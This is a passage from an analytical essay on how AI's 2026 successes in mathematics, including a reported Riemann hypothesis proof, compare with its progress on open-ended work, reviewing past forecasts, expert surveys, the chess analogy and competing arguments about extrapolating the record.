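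The gap between AI's performance in mathematics and in other work varies by type of work. For well-specified professional tasks, it narrowed until spring, and GDPval scores are now too close to the ceiling to measure much further progress. For freelance projects, the automation rate has risen more than sixfold in under a year, but it started so low that models still fail at most of them. For fiction, scholarship and the choice of research directions, nobody can say whether the gap is shrinking, because the studies used different tasks and judges and have not yet repeated the same test on successive models.

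Epoch's tasks come closest to such a repetition. In November, the month Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's overall index, on real tasks at Epoch. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. But a pass-or-fail test doesn't measure how much closer the new models came, since a model that went from meeting 65% of the criteria to meeting 90% would have failed both times.

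## Forecasts and how past forecasts have fared

Without repeated tests of open-ended work, people rely on forecasts to judge where AI is heading in it. Most of those forecasts are for dates years away. Forecasts about mathematics are easier to check because many of the events have now happened.

### What people expected in mathematics

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' predictions. By late 2025, 230 people had answered its question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), and their combined forecast was 38%. Smaller groups expected the next problem to be solved in September 2031 and the Riemann hypothesis in December 2059. According to Mowshowitz, the site's date for the Riemann hypothesis was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and was 2035 just before the announcement in November. He considers it slightly unfair to treat these as current predictions,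 because many users don't update their numbers. He assumes the real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035, but still far from 2026.

AI models did no better. The forecaster Peter Wildeford posted an exchange in which Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Even the Metaculus date implied more than that. If the chance of a proof is the same every day, and reaches one half after T days, the chance of a proof within t days is

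1 − 2^(−t/T)

With T at nine years and t at 40 days, this is about 0.8%, or 17 times Claude's figure. When Claude reviewed the mistake, it found that its biggest error was not taking the question itself as a hint that a proof might already exist.

Anthropic also gave no public sign of expecting the proof so soon. On 10 August, its *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) called asking Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis "an unreasonable challenge". Scientific American's report on the same attempt, *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, judged the problem no closer to a solution than a week earlier. The proof came just over three months later.

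Mathematicians' forecasts have a similar record. After AlphaProof's Olympiad result in 2024, Epoch AI interviewed the Fields medallists Tao, Gowers and Richard Borcherds, and the Olympiad expert Evan Chen. Borcherds guessed that AI would overtake people at research in about ten years. Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do research unassisted within three or four years, and expected a long period of collaboration first. About two years later, OpenAI's model solved hundreds of open problems from little more than a simple prompt. People chose those problems, so whether Tao was wrong depends on whether "unassisted" research includes choosing the problems. He also expected AI to help mathematicians write formal proofs within about five years, which was too cautious.

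Chen's forecast, the most optimistic of the group, was about the open-ended part of mathematics. He expected language models to be "really, really good" at generating conjectures because they can search the literature of every field at once. So far that looks premature, since in September 2026 Litt still called AI "arguably" worse than people at asking questions.

Litt himself bet against AI and conceded the bet this year. His warning to universities not to plan around AI's current weaknesses is a sensible lesson to draw from losing it.

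Gowers did better at predicting general change than particular results. In May 2026 he wrote that his comments would almost certainly be out of date within months, and guessed that by 2029 mathematical research would have changed "out of all recognition". He also imagined a mathematician usefully guiding a language model to the solution of a major problem while the model supplied the main ideas and the technical work. Six months later Alpöge described something close to that. Particular results, such as the answer to the colouring problem, still surprised Gowers, who wrote in August that he did not expect people to keep an edge on any class of problems. He was already optimistic about computers in 2000, when he predicted a "golden age" of mathematics. A team at Carnegie Mellon University linked its own computer-assisted result to that golden age this April, according to The Decoder's *AI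 keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with very accurate records in forecasting tournaments. In August and September 2025 it asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. The experts' median answers were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). Those who gave high figures stressed that mathematics is verifiable, while those who gave low ones wrote that the problems needed new concepts and that only one had been solved in 25 years.

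The experts' 10% now seems far too low as a forecast of the mathematics, but it was too high for the question as written, which counted a problem as solved only once the Clay Institute accepted the solution. The institute waits at least two years after publication, so a proof from the autumn of 2026 cannot count before late 2028. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, told Reynolds in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he answered 2% because this rule almost excluded 2027. The wording also matters for Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), where the median answer was December 2035. It requires an AI system working independently and a paper in a peer-reviewed journal, so Alpöge's proof would not settle it.

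Mayland's forecast for 2030 was 40%, twice the panel's median. The biggest influence on it was an early 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Press reports suggested that the problem was Navier–Stokes. Mayland had to decide whether the statement was hype. A Navier–Stokes result arrived about 20 months after Hassabis's statement, but it came from OpenAI.

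### Are the errors really one-sided?

Hassabis's estimate was slightly too early for the problem and has not come true for his own company. Most of the other forecasting errors reported here were underestimates of AI, perhaps partly because such errors come to light first.

Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 separate events a 5% chance of happening within one year and an even chance of happening within ten. After one year, about five of the events have happened, all long before the ten-year mark, and none of the other 95 can be late yet. Anyone who looked only at the events that had happened would wrongly conclude that the forecaster had badly underestimated the pace.

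News coverage makes this worse because correct predictions that nothing will happen are rarely reported. *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a Metaculus question by clearthis and Caracoa, covered the period before July 2025. The 73 people who answered gave it a 1% chance, and it did not happen. Not everyone underestimated the pace. The 182 people who answered Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* gave it a 58% chance, which now looks well judged. In 2026, Coinrithm, a site that collects odds from prediction markets, listed one market with a 42% chance that AI would resolve the Riemann hypothesis before 2035.

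Famous forecasts have also erred in the other direction. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took 39 years to come true. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) follows more recent forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do whatever people can do intellectually. It finds that individual forecasters generally moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024 and later in 2025. Everyone who changed a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again, so at least one of these revisions must have been in the wrong direction.

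But selection does not explain everything. The cleanest evidence comes from questions whose date and measure were fixed before the answer was known. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives an example. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute's panel predicted the longest time horizon, at a success rate of 80%, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert also gave an even chance that a model would reach eight hours by 2030. If horizons at 80% grow at the rate that Kinniment and colleagues found for horizons at 50%, doubling every 3.6 months, models would pass eight hours in about October 2026.

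Yudkowsky's point that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance is also evidence against a selection effect. So forecasters probably did greatly underestimate AI. But all of these clear misses concern work that a program can check. There is no comparable set of settled forecasts about open-ended work, so we don't know whether forecasters underestimate AI there as well. Moving every forecast date earlier because of the misses in mathematics may therefore be a correction that fits only work a program can check.

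Forecasters may also overcorrect. Within about a week of the Riemann proof, the odds on a real-money market that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but called the jump an overreaction. He thought the market's 16% chance of a verified answer before the end of 2026 was too high, and its odds for 2029 and later were too low.

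### Forecasts for broader work

The same spring survey by the Forecasting Research Institute used a strict definition of AGI. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. Panellists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system existed. They also gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it did.

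The median expert gave an 80% chance that it will happen this century and, assuming it does, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The headline date of 2050 therefore leaves out the 20% chance that it does not. Multiplying the medians, which is only approximate, gives an overall chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

Because the definition covers every occupation, the date depends on whichever one AI masters last. A system that surpassed lawyers, accountants and engineers but not historians would not qualify. An expert could expect AI to do most open-ended work well by 2035 and still give 2050 as the date.

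*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic survey about nearer dates, compared the company's staff with the American public. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 10,980 US adults and 1,334 staff answered in August, and the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed widely about the future.

| Who answered | When | Question | Answer |
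|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Year in which most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if before 2100 | 2050 (median) |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 (median) |
| US adults | August 2026 | Will AI be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030? | 39% expect it |
| Anthropic staff | August 2026 | The same | 91% expect it |
| US workers | August 2026 | Will AI be able to do at least 80% of your current work by 2030? | 5% expect it |
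| Anthropic staff | August 2026 | The same | More than half expect it |

The LEAP panel answered before any of the year's famous results, the first of which came on 20 May. Respondents to Anthropic's survey answered in the month of OpenAI's ten results, before the Navier–Stokes result, the October papers and the Riemann hypothesis result. Many respondents might answer differently now, but a result in mathematics is a good reason to change an answer about nursing or history only if progress in mathematics carries over to those fields.

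Staff at an AI company know more than the public about what is coming, but they also have a financial interest in it. Among Anthropic's staff, 59% said AI cuts the time for a task it suits to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. Much of the staff's work is programming, where tests give quick feedback, so their experience may be a poor guide to a social worker's job. Answers to the question about a Nobel-level discovery also reveal little about open-ended work, because a model could make such a discovery by solving a well-defined problem that a scientist had given it.

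The shortest forecast comes from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), published on 6 November, discusses METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, the "naive extrapolation" is superintelligence within a year. She had not worked on the study or seen the unredacted report. Her estimate is more than two decades earlier than the panel's median.

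### The comparison with chess

People have drawn broad conclusions about intelligence from one hard, checkable field before. Newell, Cliff Shaw and Simon wrote in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that only a program with general intelligence would ever beat everyone at chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions.

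People reason similarly about mathematics today. In April, Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon told Quanta Magazine that companies were interested in AI for mathematics because people saw machine learning combined with mathematical precision as "the key to general intelligence". Before the Riemann proof, Sutherland, who later logged the checks on it, made a remark much like Hofstadter's. He said in Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* that he would not want to meet an AI that could prove the hypothesis, and that if an AI did prove it, mathematicians' jobs would be "the least of our problems". He was assuming that only a system with very broad abilities could prove the hypothesis.

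The comparison with chess holds in two respects. Chess and formal proof both have rules that a program can apply instantly, so a machine can practise without a teacher, and in both it helps to search far more possibilities than a person can. Hofstadter wrongly assumed that a task which requires general intelligence in people must also require it in machines. When Mayland forecast the Millennium problems, he raised his estimate for mathematics because of a related idea, Moravec's paradox, which is that tasks hard for people are often easy for computers, and the reverse. But the paradox is equally a reason to expect less from machines at tasks that people find easy.

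The comparison with chess fails in a more important respect. Deep Blue was built for chess, whereas Claude and Astra are general models that also write essays, answer legal questions and program. Language models could write a passable essay years before they could prove a new theorem. The open question is whether getting better at mathematics makes such a model better at other work, and Deep Blue offers no evidence on this because it had no other abilities to improve.

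We also can't be sure how much the models' generality mattered. If a system trained only on formal mathematics could prove equally difficult theorems, then proving the Riemann hypothesis, like playing chess, would not need broad intelligence. If specialised systems kept failing where general ones succeeded, Sutherland's assumption would look much more plausible.

Go lies between the two cases. Yates calls the Riemann proof the "Move 37" of mathematics, after a move that astonished experts when the program AlphaGo played it against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's skill did not carry over to other work, but the method of its successor, AlphaZero, did.

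Borcherds told Epoch AI that 20 or 30 years ago strong chess players had assured him that computers would never understand certain things about the game and would soon hit a wall. Computers never hit that wall, and he would not be surprised if the same were true in mathematics. His view doesn't conflict with the lesson of Hofstadter's error, which was to infer from one field to others, because Borcherds was talking about progress within a single field.

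### Two ways to extrapolate the record

People who expect AI progress in mathematics to carry over to open-ended intellectual work often start from the same record as people who doubt it.

Premise 1: Experts and forecasters named many things that AI could not do, or would not do for years.

Premise 2: AI then did most of them, usually sooner than expected.

Premise 3: Developers achieved this by improving general models, without a special solution for each barrier.

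Premise 4: Good judgement, taste and the other abilities that still seem to be missing are barriers of the same kind.

Conclusion: AI will acquire these abilities too, probably sooner than most people expect.

The first two premises are well supported. In a further example, from theoretical physics, the former physicist Matt von Hippel publicly challenged AI companies to do a particular calculation in a simplified theory of particles. Von Hippel (2026) reports in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, on Anthropic's website, that Claude succeeded within about a month. The second premise does depend on who keeps the list of barriers, because people repeat stories of barriers that fell and forget those that did not. Premise 3 is roughly right, although reinforcement learning with automatic marking is a special solution for a whole class of barriers.

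The argument depends mostly on premise 4, and nothing in the record directly supports it. For his challenge, for example, von Hippel deliberately chose a problem whose obstacle was the size of the computation, because nobody knows how hard a new idea is to find until someone finds it. Claude's success is therefore strong evidence about its ability to do long computations but weak evidence about its ability to find new ideas.

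The doubters' argument attacks that premise.

Premise 1: The named barriers that have fallen were all in checkable work.

Premise 2: The checks helped to bring them down, because they supplied rewards during training or picked out the attempts that had worked.

Premise 3: Open-ended work has no such check.

Conclusion: The record does not tell us whether, or when, AI will master open-ended work.

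This conclusion gives no more reason to expect a lasting human advantage than to expect that advantage to end. Premise 2 fits what is known about how developers train models, although how much checking went into the October proofs is still unknown.

Premise 1 is easier to challenge. Professionals rather than programs judged the office tasks on which models improved so quickly, and readers preferred short AI passages to those of expert writers. A skeptic can fairly reply that those tasks came with clear instructions and a style to match. But that reply becomes empty if people call every task checkable as soon as AI can do it, so anyone who makes it would have to say beforehand which tasks they count as open-ended.

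The optimistic argument predicts that open-ended abilities will improve along with the others, so a long gap would count against it. Models designed evaluations in November, and METR's staff found none of them useful. At the current rate, a 27-hour time horizon would grow to roughly 270 hours in a year. If that happened and METR's staff still found nothing useful, it would be hard to argue that judgement was just the next barrier for models to overcome. One bad year could be an accident, or developers might not have been trying, so the evidence would be much stronger if the failures continued over several generations of models despite a serious effort.

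The doubters' argument would be weaker if training a leading model only on checkable work clearly improved its open-ended work, as judged by people who didn't know which version they were reading. Progress in mathematics would then be evidence of progress in other work. The argument would also be weaker if AI repeatedly succeeded at a task that both sides had agreed to call open-ended. Chen's prediction suggests a test of this kind, in which mathematicians would receive conjectures from models and colleagues without knowing the source, and researchers would count how many of each the mathematicians were still working on three years later. Fashion influences what mathematicians work on, so the count would be an imperfect measure of quality. But it would depend on what they did with the ideas over years, so a model could not raise its score merely by writing in a pleasing style.
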